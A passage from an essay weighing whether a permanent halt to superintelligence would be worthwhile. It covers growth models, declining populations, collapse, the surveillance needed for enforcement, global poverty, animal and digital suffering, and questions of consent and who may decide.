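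In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) turn this idea into an economic model. Once any risky technology exists, they argue, further progress can lower the total risk by bringing protective technologies sooner. It also makes people richer, and so willing to give up more for safety. For example, a town with a chemical plant whose valves sometimes leak is in danger until engineers design a safe valve. If that would take fifty years, working twice as fast would cut the period of danger to twenty-five, while stopping work would make the danger permanent. The model implies that the safest rate of progress is usually above zero and may be high.

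But Trammell and Aschenbrenner also accept that stagnation can lower risk by preventing the most dangerous experiments from ever happening. Growth can also be too fast, if doubling the pace of experiments more than doubles the danger. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubted that hurrying through a dangerous period would help if the peak danger was high enough. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be that dangerous can accept the model and still oppose building it.

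The model is an objection to stopping technology in general, but a halt to AI would stop only one part of it. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They would like to see more nuclear power plants built, and to let biochemists do more experiments on making people healthier. They would also allow medical AI, with oversight, as long as it didn't become dangerously general.

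*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* replies that pausing AI today would be like pausing electricity in 1880, which would have slowed almost every other technology. The comparison is fair in that AI also affects many fields, but a halt would leave people with the AI they already have. It would be closer to freezing the design of the generator while engineers went on wiring houses and inventing washing machines. Progress would be slower than if AI kept improving, though nobody knows by how much.

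The background risk has also changed since Ord published his estimates. *The Precipice Revisited* reports that existential risk from climate change has fallen, because emissions are well below the worst projections and scientists have ruled out some of the more extreme climate responses. Nuclear risk has risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to war, and Ord expects arsenals to grow again. Pandemic risk has changed in both directions. Companies produced several Covid vaccines within a year, far faster than usual, but language models are making it easier to learn how to engineer a virus. Scientists and governments achieved most of these improvements without advanced AI, and AI is partly responsible for the added risk.

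In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander made one of the gloomiest forecasts for a world without AI. He thought it more likely than not that within a hundred years we would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela". He expected that either synthetic biology would kill us or a mixture of economic stagnation, authoritarian politics and falling birth rates would wear civilization down. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. He didn't conclude that companies should rush ahead, and he supported short, carefully designed pauses.

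The two percentages are hard to compare, because one is about the end of the world and the other includes becoming as poor and badly governed as Venezuela. A critic pointed out that Alexander's sources mostly described slower growth or political intolerance, which have often coexisted with progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament considered biological threats less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause a catastrophe. The superforecasters gave biological threats a 1.8% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. That is far below Alexander's forecast, though it may be too low now, since the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out.

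### Fewer people and fewer ideas

A halted civilization could also shrink to almost nothing without any disaster. In many countries, women now have about 1.5 children on average, below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep the population steady. At that rate, each generation is about 70% as large as the one before. If the whole world stayed at that rate, its population would drop from 8.2 billion to below 300 million in ten generations, and to a few thousand in roughly 1,300 years.

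Charles Jones, whose models of extinction risk and growth appeared earlier, examined what this would do to progress in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). In his model, people produce ideas that make everyone richer. If the population shrinks steadily, new ideas dwindle and living standards level off while humanity slowly disappears. A simple version shows how little growth might be left. Suppose knowledge grows at 2% a year today, that this rate is proportional to population, and that the population falls by 1% a year. Knowledge would then stop growing at about seven times its present level. If ideas also get harder to find as people discover more of them, as Jones thinks, it may not even double.

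The economist Robin Hanson expects a shrinking world economy to stop innovating for generations. He thinks it would recover only when small religious communities with large families, such as the Amish, had grown to replace today's majority. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America, and their number doubles about every twenty years. At that pace, there would be about 400 million in two centuries. But communities that have large families now may not keep having them, and their grandchildren may want a different life.

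Hanson's forecast makes extinction through low birth rates look unlikely, but it raises another problem for the good-enough argument. The people who inherit the world might have little interest in the modern life that the halt was meant to preserve. They might be perfectly happy, and the species would survive. But Premise 4 is that a halted civilization would keep what it has, and this one would have become a different civilization.

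AI could replace the missing scientists, and Jones suggested that automation might continue to produce new ideas as the population shrank. Existing systems already do some of this work, so they would ease the problem if AI were halted at today's level. But they might not solve it if discoveries kept getting harder and the systems never improved.

### Collapse and recovery

H.F. preferred even certain collapse to a 5% risk of extinction from AGI, arguing that neither resource exhaustion nor nuclear war would kill everyone. Ord likewise says there is no known scientific way for a war with current arsenals to cause extinction, though he warns that the arsenals may grow.

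H.F.'s trade looks bad for people alive today. A 5% chance of killing 8.2 billion people is an expected loss of about 410 million lives. The Black Death killed perhaps a tenth of the world's population, which would be 820 million people today. A collapse that deadly would be worse for the living than the 5% risk, so H.F.'s case has to depend on future generations.

The number of collapses also matters. A commenter in the same thread worried about a nuclear war every 200 years, which would mean fifty wars over H.F.'s 10,000 years. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of causing extinction, the total chance would be about 39%. To keep the total below 5%, the chance per war would have to be less than about 1 in 1,000. That seems believable for one war, but for it to hold across all fifty, the survivors of each would need to rebuild before the next, and people would have to avoid inventing anything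 deadlier than nuclear weapons for 10,000 years.

Europe's population recovered from the Black Death in roughly two centuries, which is encouraging, but no collapse has yet hit every advanced society at once. When the Western Roman Empire fell, for example, China and Constantinople survived. Survivors of a global collapse would find the most accessible coal and oil already gone, though they would also find scrap metal, libraries and crops that farmers had improved over thousands of years.

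A collapse would probably also end the halt. The inspectors, courts and treaties would disappear, but books on computing might survive, and people who rebuilt an industrial civilization could develop AI again without knowing why their ancestors had stopped. H.F.'s choice would then be between a 5% risk now and a collapse followed, perhaps centuries later, by the same 5% risk. The halt would still be worth something to anyone who thinks those centuries would be good, but much less than H.F. claimed.

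### The price of keeping a halt in force

Even if we assume that a halt succeeds, it matters how. A town could be free of burglary because its people are honest or because the police have put a camera in every bedroom, and we wouldn't think the two equally good. A halt caused by an unexpected technical obstacle would need no enforcement. But if people could build superintelligence and some wanted to, somebody would have to stop them in every generation, and the halted world would include whatever that required.

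Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that such a pause would eventually require a great deal of enforcement. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945. If the first superintelligence would cost $10 billion to train, and that price halved every two and a half years, it would cost about $10,000 after fifty years. Better algorithms would bring the price down faster. Barnett cites an estimate that, in computer vision, the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every nine months. A government could begin by inspecting a few hundred data centers, but decades later it might have to inspect offices and homes.

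Governments could slow this by stopping progress in chips too, although that would extend the halt from AI to computing hardware in general. Algorithms are harder to control because researchers often improve them through small experiments and share the results in papers. Preventing that for ever would mean policing what people write to one another. Barnett concludes that keeping an indefinite halt in place for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he is uncertain.

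Max Tegmark describes such a world in *Life 3.0* (2017), in a scenario named after George Orwell's *1984*. Humans remain in charge, and a surveillance state permanently prevents research that could lead to superintelligence. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom asks what we would have done if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by heating sand in a microwave oven.

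Bostrom thinks humanity might survive a black ball only with much stronger policing and global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer. If the computer detects something suspicious, an official watches the feed and can send a drone or the police.

East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees for some 16 million people. At that ratio, monitoring today's world would require more than 45 million employees, not counting informers. AI could now do most of the watching, and a permanent halt would leave the systems capable of it in place. It would also give governments a lasting reason to want this kind of surveillance.

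A permanent halt would give a few institutions unusual power. The inspectors would need to understand forbidden research well enough to recognize it, so they would be among the few people able to carry it out. The companies that owned the best models on the day of the halt would never face a better competitor unless governments forced them to share. Dictatorships have usually ended because the dictator died, a foreign rival won or people saw that those in neighboring countries lived better. If one authority enforced the halt everywhere, the last two could no longer happen.

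In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose warns that enforcing a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe in itself. In the earlier example, building superintelligence has a 90% chance of keeping a good-enough world. If permanent tyranny is worth nothing, like extinction, a halt is better only if its chance of leading to tyranny is below 10%. If tyranny is worth half as much as a good-enough world, the limit rises to 20%. If it is as bad as a good-enough world is good, the limit falls to 5%.

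These limits rest on the generous assumption that superintelligence itself brings no risk of tyranny. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence wouldn't need loyal soldiers or officials, and nobody could organize against him in secret. If building superintelligence were as likely to end in tyranny as halting, this objection to a halt would mostly disappear. The objection depends on how much a halt would raise or lower the risk of tyranny compared with building superintelligence, and no one has a good estimate of that.

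Alexander thought it silly to worry about world dictatorship, because treaties usually fail by never coming into force or by not working. His argument is reassuring about the treaties governments are likely to sign. But it doesn't help someone who defends a permanent halt by assuming the halt works, since a treaty too weak to oppress anyone may also be too weak to stop superintelligence for ten thousand years.

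### Can a ban stay narrow?

A ban on the largest training runs would be far less intrusive than freedom tags. *Can a technology really be stopped?* points out that most people don't own dozens of advanced AI chips. They could keep using chatbots and self-driving cars, and would notice little except that ChatGPT changed less often. Private companies already can't enrich uranium without government oversight, and few people think this makes ordinary life unfree. Better ways of checking what chips are doing would let governments restrict even less.

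This is a strong reply for the next few decades. As long as dangerous AI needs huge data centers, inspectors can concentrate on a small number of buildings that each use as much electricity as a city. The reply weakens if small computers eventually become powerful enough to run or train dangerous AI. Uranium has stayed hard to enrich for eighty years, but computation has become cheaper almost every year. The human brain shows that about 1.4 kilograms of matter can support human intelligence, although that doesn't prove anyone could train a superintelligence on something so small.

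A strong taboo could reduce the need for surveillance. Hardly anyone tries to clone human beings, and governments haven't needed cameras in every laboratory to prevent it. But cloning a person brings little money or power, while superintelligence could make its owner immensely rich. A single violation of a ban on superintelligence might also kill everyone, whereas one secret clone wouldn't endanger anyone else. A taboo would therefore have to deter nearly everyone, and governments would still have to find the people it didn't deter.

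*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* criticizes Bostrom's solution because protective technology sometimes makes surveillance unnecessary. Vaccines, drugs and protective equipment can reduce the danger from engineered diseases without mass surveillance, and a state that did watch everyone might not use its power to stop a pandemic. This is a good argument about diseases, but it is harder to apply to superintelligence, because the best defense against one superintelligence might be another, which the halt would also forbid.

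Barnett also fears that habits of control would outlast their purpose, just as East Germans' political attitudes still differ from those of West Germans decades after reunification. Surveillance might begin with AI, then spread to engineered viruses, where it could save many lives, and later to political opponents. A halted civilization might therefore have to choose how much background risk to accept to stay free. Watching its laboratories and computers more closely would improve its chance of lasting 10,000 years, but would make it less certain that people living then still had the kind of life the halt was meant to protect.

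## For whom is the present good enough?

A permanent halt would protect the lives people have now, and some of those lives are much worse than others. A retired teacher in Denmark may readily accept premise 1 of the good-enough argument, that human life is good enough or would be with modest improvement, but a mother in northern Nigeria who has buried two children probably won't. Animals can't tell us whether the present is good enough for them, but people kill far more of them each year than there are human beings.

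### Who falls short

According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people, about one in ten, live on less than $3 a day. The bank adjusts for local prices, so $3 means roughly what it would buy in the United States. Its *Poverty* page gives a figure of around 2.3 billion for 1990, but the share of people this poor hasn't fallen since 2019. Nearly half of humanity, 3.7 billion people, live on less than $8.30 a day.

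Every human being grows up in the world H.F. described, but in the real one 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, according to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026). That is about 13,000 a day, or roughly one child in 27. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) reports that these deaths have fallen by more than half since 2000, but that the decline has slowed by over 60% since 2015.

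### Worth living, decent, or not for sale

Whether these people's lives are good enough depends on the standard. The lowest standard is a life worth living, meaning one that is better for the person than no life at all. A rough estimate on the blog Astral Codex Ten puts a life only just worth living at about the tenth percentile of happiness. If happiness went with income, that would be an American on about $15,000 a year, or $41 a day. Most people in the world live on less, so the estimate would imply that most human lives aren't worth living, which few of the people living them would accept. According to the post, though, Indians and Americans at the tenth percentile may be about equally happy.

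Being worth living is too low a standard for calling a life good enough. An innocent man serving a life sentence may be glad to be alive, but we wouldn't call his life good enough if we could free him.

A better standard is a decent life, with enough money, reasonable health, safety and some freedom. The World Bank measures how far people fall short of $28 a day, and an article on GlobalDev, a blog about development research, proposes an upper poverty line of $21.50. If everyone's income grew by 2% a year, a person on $8.30 a day would reach $28 in 61 years, and a person on $3 would reach it in 113. The "modest improvement" in premise 1 would therefore mean raising the poorest people's incomes more than ninefold. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, calculates that if countries stay on their current paths, the share of people below $3 a day will rise from about 10% to about 15% by 2050, an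 increase of more than 600 million people.

Another standard for "good enough" is a life that the person living it would not risk for a better one. The test has to involve risk because almost anyone would accept an improvement that carried none. A rich man with motor neurone disease might take the gamble, while a poor woman with healthy children might refuse it at any odds. This standard comes closest to what premise 3 is about, but it depends on each person's wishes, and no civilization could meet it for everyone. A decent life suits the argument better, because a halted world could conceivably provide one for nearly everybody, and people who had one would have something worth refusing to gamble.

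### Does satisfaction level off?

If people stopped getting happier above some moderate income, that income would be a natural threshold for a good-enough life. In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' daily mood stopped improving above about $75,000 a year, although their satisfaction with their lives as a whole kept rising. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth, who had asked more than 33,000 working Americans about their mood at random moments, found no such limit.

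Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. They reported in 2023 that happiness levels off only among the least happy fifth of people, at an income of around $100,000. They thought this was because money can't relieve the miseries that remain, such as bereavement or depression. For most other people, happiness keeps rising with income. In 2024 Killingsworth added data on very wealthy people and found that they were happier than people on middle incomes. The gap was nearly three times as large as the one between people on middle and low incomes.

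This counts against drawing the line at a comfortable middle-class income, but the gains are small. Between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, typical happiness differs by only about five points on a 100-point scale. That range spans about four doublings of income, each adding little more than a point. The pattern looks like the log utility in Jones's model, which has no ceiling, though a survey scale that stops at 100 can't show whether well-being has a ceiling higher up. Cheerfulness may also help people earn more. But Swedish lottery winners, who didn't earn their prizes, were more satisfied with their lives even years later, so money probably explains part of the pattern.

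People can also be satisfied with very little money. In a survey that Eric Galbraith and colleagues published in 2024, nearly 3,000 people in 19 small communities, many of them Indigenous, rated their lives at 6.8 out of 10 on average. That is about the same as in rich countries, though money incomes in these communities were mostly below $1,000 a year. By contrast, Afghans rated their lives at 1.4 on average in the 2025 World Happiness Report. H.F. could fairly cite the 19 communities as evidence that a good life doesn't need advanced technology. But surveys only reach survivors, so they leave out children who died of diseases such as malaria.

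### What money could fix, and what it couldn't

People could end most extreme poverty without superintelligence or much sacrifice. If officials knew exactly how much every household had, they could bring everyone up to the poverty line for 0.08% of world output a year. In practice they have to guess from signs such as what a house is made of, so some of the money would go to people who are less poor. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates that, even so, cash transfers could cut extreme poverty to 1% of the world's population for $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of world output, using an older poverty line of $2.15 a day. The newer $3 line raises the cost by 64% in the 34 countries the study covers. If the increase were the same everywhere, the transfers would cost about 0.46% of world output.

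Most child deaths are preventable too, with vaccines, skilled care at birth and treatment for malnutrition. In rich countries about 5 children in 1,000 die before the age of five, compared with about 37 worldwide. If every country matched the rich ones, more than four million of the 4.9 million young children who die each year would survive.

Money won't be enough everywhere, though. Mahler lists 43 countries that are not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10% by 2050, and 33 of them suffer from conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption. Cash transfers don't end civil wars, and a superintelligence might help either side in one.

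Incurable illness is a stronger reason than poverty to want more capable AI, because affordable help for the poor already exists. About 57 million people had dementia in 2021, and no amount of money could have cured any of them. Scientists might find a cure with the AI of 2026, but nobody can promise that, and ageing looks harder still. A defender of a halt can offer people with dementia only the hope that research will succeed without better AI.

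### Do the worst-off have less to lose?

Nick Bostrom uses such differences to argue for moving faster. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he considers prioritarianism, the view that the same benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Suppose you could give $100 to a poor woman or a rich man. She would usually benefit more. But even if he had run out of cash for a taxi home and would benefit just as much, a prioritarian would give it to her.

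Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. In a simple example with made-up numbers, each year of life scores from 0 to 10, success would give everyone another 100 years at 10, and failure would kill everyone.

| Person | What they have left now | After a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
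| Woman of 80 in constant pain | 5 years at 3 = 15 | 1,000 | 98.5% |
| Poor farmer of 40 | 25 years at 4 = 100 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Comfortable student of 20 | 60 years at 8 = 480 | 1,000 | 52% |

A planner who counted the three equally would accept a risk of up to 80%, and one who counted the woman and the farmer twice would accept up to 86%. Giving priority to the worst-off makes only a modest difference in this example, because their larger potential gains already add more to an ordinary sum.

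It makes more difference to timing. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. The student should wait, since ten more years at 8 and a 90% chance of the prize are worth 980, compared with 800 for launching now. The old woman has perhaps a one in five chance of living that long, so waiting is worth about 195 to her, and she should want the launch today.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries can expect to die sooner, on average, than people in rich ones, and so have less time to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but he says this only narrows the gap in remaining years.

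Bostrom also asks whether the young have a stronger claim because they have lived less. Suppose a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old have the same genetic disease, which will kill them both at thirty, and there is one dose of a drug that would let either live to fifty. He finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has the better claim. He thinks total lifespan is a more plausible measure of how fortunate someone is than the years they have already lived.

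But Bostrom measures lifespans in a world where nobody builds superintelligence. If a launch killed everyone tomorrow, an eighty-year-old woman would have had eighty years of life and her five-year-old great-granddaughter only five. About a quarter of humanity is under fifteen. A prioritarian who cares most about the people who would end up worst off if things went wrong should therefore be more cautious than Bostrom suggests. The dispute over which kind of prioritarian is right is old and not specific to AI.

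### Would the poor get their share?

The farmer's 90% limit holds only if he will share fully in the benefits. Bostrom says his paper doesn't cover who benefits, but for the poor that is the main question. If a successful launch had only a one in ten chance of improving the farmer's life, and otherwise left it as it is, his limit would fall to 47%. If the chance were one in a hundred, his limit would be 8%, between the median estimates of the danger of 5% and 10% in the last two AI Impacts surveys.

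We have good reasons to doubt that he would share fully. Children still die for lack of treatments that doctors have had for decades. According to the United Nations' *No poverty*, 3.8 billion people have no social protection, such as a pension or sickness benefit. In Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth*, the World Bank's Gaurav Nayyar calls AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity for developing countries. But the article also reports that nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet. Pupils in these schools can't use the AI that already exists, and more capable AI wouldn't help them until someone connects their schools, which a halt wouldn't prevent.

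Redistribution also weakens the case for the gamble. If transfers and clinics raised the farmer's life from 4 to 8, he would have 200 to lose instead of 100, and his limit would fall from 90% to 80%. Helping him would cost half a cent in the dollar, so it would be odd to leave him poor and then cite his poverty as a reason to risk everyone's life.

An optimist can answer that sharing becomes easier as the world gets richer. If superintelligence made the economy ten times larger, the same transfers would take about a twentieth of a cent of each dollar, and even very stingy owners might pay that. The history of vaccines and mobile phones supports this to some extent. But the owners would also need everyone else less. Governments have often extended schooling and health care partly because they wanted capable workers and soldiers, and they would no longer have that reason in a country run by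 machines.

Poverty therefore weakens premise 1 more than it weakens the case for a halt. The present isn't good enough for billions of poor people, but their poverty gives them a reason to want superintelligence only if the rich would share its benefits more readily than they now share their money.

### Eleven animals a year for every person

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, most of them chickens, according to UN Food and Agriculture Organization data compiled in Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). That is about eleven for every human being, or nearly 800 over an average human life. The total excludes fish, which the organization counts only by weight. The number of land animals slaughtered rose by about 1.85% in a year, more than twice as fast as the human population, and at that rate it would double in 38 years.

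A count of deaths doesn't measure how much the animals suffered, and some lived well. But even if a slaughtered animal's death mattered only a thousandth as much as a person's, the annual toll would be equivalent to 88 million human deaths, more than the 62 million that occur each year. Premise 1 covers only human life. Anyone who gives animals even this much weight can't call our civilization good enough just because people are content with it.

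In the forum discussion, H.F. agreed, calling the treatment of animals atrocious and naming animal welfare as a main concern, but didn't see how AGI would help. H.F. said people could stop eating meat or grow it from cells, and doubted that growing it would need AI. One commenter thought the number of tortured animals was a reason not to accept a world where AI progress had stopped, though not yet a reason to speed up AGI. Another hoped that AI would free people from work and leave them more sensitive to animal welfare.

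History gives little support to that hope. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* points out that the Industrial Revolution accelerated economic growth but also led to factory farming. Halting technology in 1750 would have spared billions of animals from factory farms, but children would have kept dying at 1750 rates. Superintelligence might make meat without animals so cheap that factory farms close, or it might make the farms more efficient.

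Wild animals are a harder case. A cod lays millions of eggs, and in a stable population only about two of the young survive to replace their parents. If the others can feel anything, most of what they feel may be hunger or being eaten. People can sometimes help wild animals, as when governments in western Europe nearly eliminated rabies in foxes by scattering bait containing a vaccine. But nobody knows how to reduce hunger and predation across a whole ocean without doing more harm than good, and a civilization that permanently halted AI progress might never learn.

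### Suffering on a larger scale

People with suffering-focused views, who think reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness, often worry about what a technologically advanced civilization would spread. Tomasik's *Risks of astronomical future suffering* (2011) argues that settling space would probably increase total suffering. Settlers might fill other planets with wild animals or run simulations so detailed that the creatures in them could feel pain. The version published by the Center on Long-Term Risk adds that a superintelligence needn't have any empathy for them. An AI that killed all humans might therefore leave behind something much worse than an empty universe.

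In *Omelas and Space Colonization*, Tomasik compares a future of space settlement to Ursula Le Guin's story of a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, though he thinks the comparison is too favorable to space settlement. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* gives an example with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy beings. Only one in ten billion would be unhappy, but there would be about a hundred trillion unhappy beings for every human who has ever lived.

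Neither Tomasik nor his fellow campaigner Magnus Vinding calls for a halt, though all this may seem to support one. Tomasik recommends making a future in space better if it happens, without opposing other people's wish to go there. Vinding, in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, suggests that people may have a better chance of avoiding accidental harm if AI grows slowly. He puts much of his hope in better values and institutions, which people could pursue with or without a halt. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* describes a disagreement over whether AI should be the priority.

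The philosopher Thomas Metzinger comes closer to proposing a halt. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He feared that people might cause an explosion of suffering in machines before they understood what they had done. The ban would not limit capability, so it would allow a superintelligence that certainly felt nothing. It would also be temporary, and he wanted people to revise it as they learned more.

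A permanent halt to more capable AI would protect digital minds less well than it seems, because companies could keep running today's systems, and cheaper computers would let them run many more copies. If those systems can suffer, their suffering could multiply despite the halt. If they can't, but more advanced ones could, the halt would prevent a great deal of suffering. Nobody knows which is true, so someone mainly worried about digital suffering has more reason to want Metzinger's ban than a permanent halt.

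The balance between digital and natural suffering is just as uncertain. Suppose superintelligence brings a one in a million chance of a future with 10²⁵ suffering beings, or 10¹⁹ on average. A halted world that killed 88 billion farm animals a year for 10,000 years would kill about 10¹⁵, so the halt looks far better. But perhaps 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If they can suffer and live for about a year, 10²³ of them would suffer over the same 10,000 years. A superintelligence with a one in a thousand chance of ending their suffering would spare 10²⁰ on average, and the halt now looks worse. The probabilities are invented, but the reversal shows that a suffering-focused case for a halt depends on guesses about insects as well as machines.

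### The empty universe

A commenter asked H.F. to choose between an eternal utopia with one second of headache and nothing at all. H.F. first chose nothing, out of fear that serious suffering might emerge later in any inhabited universe, not because of the headache. The commenter replied that a perfect utopia rules this out by definition. H.F. then found utopia much more attractive, though "not necessarily from a moral perspective".

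H.F.'s reason for the first answer undermines the good-enough argument. If the mere possibility of serious suffering makes an empty universe better than a utopia, then an empty universe is certainly better than the world of 2026, where thousands of children die every day. Someone who believes that can't also say the present is good enough. H.F. defended the focus on suffering by saying that happiness is too subjective to measure, whereas the causes of suffering are much the same everywhere. But the good-enough argument depends on happiness, or something else of value, counting for a good deal, because otherwise a halt would have nothing to protect.

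One can give suffering extra weight without going that far. A parent may think that a child's leukaemia matters more than any number of birthday parties and still be glad that the child was born. On this moderate view, human life can be worth protecting while poverty, disease and factory farming remain urgent. Its supporters could accept a halt to protect what is good now, but they would have to keep working on these problems with whatever tools remained.

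## Who may decide for everyone?

The planner in the earlier example, who counted an old woman, a farmer and a student equally, would launch superintelligence at any risk of extinction up to 80%. The student's own limit was 52%. At a risk of 70%, a launch would raise the group's expected total but worsen the student's prospects, so the planner would be risking her life to benefit the other two. She could reasonably question his right to do that.

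Most of us think a gamble can be wrong to impose even when the odds are good. A surgeon who is sure that an operation would help still may not operate on a competent adult who refuses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out, one patient with no expertise can veto some treatments. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* gives two reasons why consent might also matter for deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming: people should have some say in decisions that affect them, and it is normally wrong to put people at serious risk without their agreement.

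### The taxi at the bridge

Häggström compares Sam Altman, deciding in 2025 whether to release GPT-5, to a taxi driver who would risk everyone in the car to save five minutes at an opening drawbridge. The driver at least asks his passengers first. Both men want to do something useful, and in both cases the possible harm is far greater than the benefit they hope for.

Häggström also lists three differences, all of which he thinks give Altman even more reason for restraint than the driver has. The driver knows the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The AI decision involves much larger benefits, but also eight billion lives instead of four. And Altman has asked hardly any of those people for permission.

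The size of the benefits doesn't clearly support him. Jumping would save only five minutes, and the passengers will be fine if they wait. Suppose instead that a woman is in the taxi with her father and her small son. Her father is having a heart attack, the hospital is across the canal, and a five-minute wait would raise his chance of dying by ten percentage points. Jumping means 0.04 expected deaths (a 1% chance of killing four people) and waiting means 0.1, so a driver who only counted deaths would jump.

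This case is closer to the choice about AI, because some passengers are dying and others aren't. If the woman and her father both say yes, many people would forgive the driver for jumping. If she says no, it is much less clear that her father's need for a hospital entitles him to risk her life, and her son is too young to consent.

The nearest real precedent is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and judged it very unlikely, though their report called further work "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere couldn't have caught fire, but the people in charge didn't know that, and they had asked nobody outside a secret project. The good outcome doesn't show that they had the right to take the risk. Häggström finds a similar call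 for more research in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model probably couldn't copy itself and gather resources on its own.

### Eight billion vetoes

If everyone could veto a decision the way a patient can refuse treatment, nobody could do much. Even if only one person in a million objected, there would be 8,200 vetoes. Häggström accepts that such a rule would have stopped the technological progress that made the world rich. Nobody got unanimous permission for cars, even though they kill pedestrians who never owned one. A universal veto wouldn't clearly favor a halt, because people who wanted superintelligence could veto the halt, and the result would depend on whether halting or continuing counted as doing nothing.

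A majority vote avoids the deadlock, but if 51% of humanity voted to build superintelligence, about four billion people would face a risk they hadn't accepted. Häggström cites Sven Ove Hansson's view that such a vote doesn't count as informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Unlike a patient who can leave the hospital, people who objected would have no way to leave the planet. A referendum would also let voters only accept or reject a plan that someone else had drafted, when many might prefer a different one.

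Wong examines two substitutes for asking people directly. One is implied consent, which infers permission from the risks people accept elsewhere. Economists similarly put a price on a life by looking at how much extra pay people want for dangerous work. Wong doubts that the values people follow in a market carry over to other decisions. A roofer who accepts a dangerous job for higher pay can quit, and he hasn't agreed to anything on behalf of his neighbors.

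The other substitute is hypothetical consent, or what people would agree to under fair conditions. Someone could read Bostrom's models as the contract that a person who wanted only more good years would sign. But it's unclear why an agreement nobody has made should bind anyone. The terms also depend on what makes a life good. H.F. and a person who hopes to live for a thousand years could both be rational and still sign different contracts. Wong thinks geoengineering already has this problem, since it would change the conditions in which people live well, and superintelligence would change them much more.

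Wong doesn't choose between these models. He argues that people's preferred model depends on the kind of democracy they believe in. Those who want citizens to take part directly will ask for explicit consent, while those content with elected representatives may accept a decision by legitimate institutions. For AI, though, no elected institution represents everybody. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with 1.4 billion.

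Häggström asks for democratic consent instead of giving each person a veto. He wants elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue and voters understand it, and wrote in 2025 that we had neither. In *Full speed ahead!*, he says that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. American politics has moved a little in this direction. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes data centers as a prominent issue in major races before the November midterms. But a vote about data centers doesn't show whether voters consent to superintelligence, and Americans are only about 4% of the world's population.

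He takes it as a sign of elitism that Bostrom's paper on timing never mentions consent. He considers the defense that people are confused about what they want and would accept the gamble if they thought clearly. He calls this paternalism, which he accepts in some forms, but not when it might kill everybody. Bostrom could reply that he was asking when a launch would be good for people, not who may order one. Similarly, a doctor can conclude that surgery is in a patient's interest and still need her consent. The reply is fair, but it means Bostrom's calculations could never justify a launch by themselves.

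### A halt needs permission too

A 40-year-old man with motor neurone disease might accept a 10% risk of extinction for a good chance of a cure. Nobody would ask him before imposing a permanent halt either. If building superintelligence requires the approval of a majority of the world, perhaps forbidding it forever should too. Häggström demands this approval only for building, so he treats not building as the default.

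One defense of this default is that killing people is worse than letting them die. Suppose a launch would either kill everyone or save everyone now alive from ever dying, while under a halt they would all eventually die of natural causes. If killing someone is no worse than letting them die, launching is better at any risk below 100%. If killing is ten times as bad, the highest acceptable risk is 10%, and if it is a hundred times as bad, 1%. These limits should be somewhat lower, because a failed launch would kill people decades before they would otherwise have died. Someone can therefore accept all of Bostrom's life-expectancy figures and still oppose a launch.

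The builders wouldn't intend to kill anyone, but neither does a reckless driver, and we usually blame him more than a passer-by who fails to help the victim.

The distinction supports a halt less than it first seems to, because enforcing a halt goes further than failing to rescue people. If every AI company chose to stop, they would be like swimmers who stay on the beach while someone drowns. A government that forbids them to continue is more like a man who holds back the lifeguard, which is much closer to killing. He would need a very good reason, such as that the lifeguard was about to drive a speedboat through a crowd of children. Similarly, the danger to people who haven't agreed to be put at risk could justify an enforced halt. But if the risk from superintelligence were only one in a billion, governments would struggle to justify holding back a cure.

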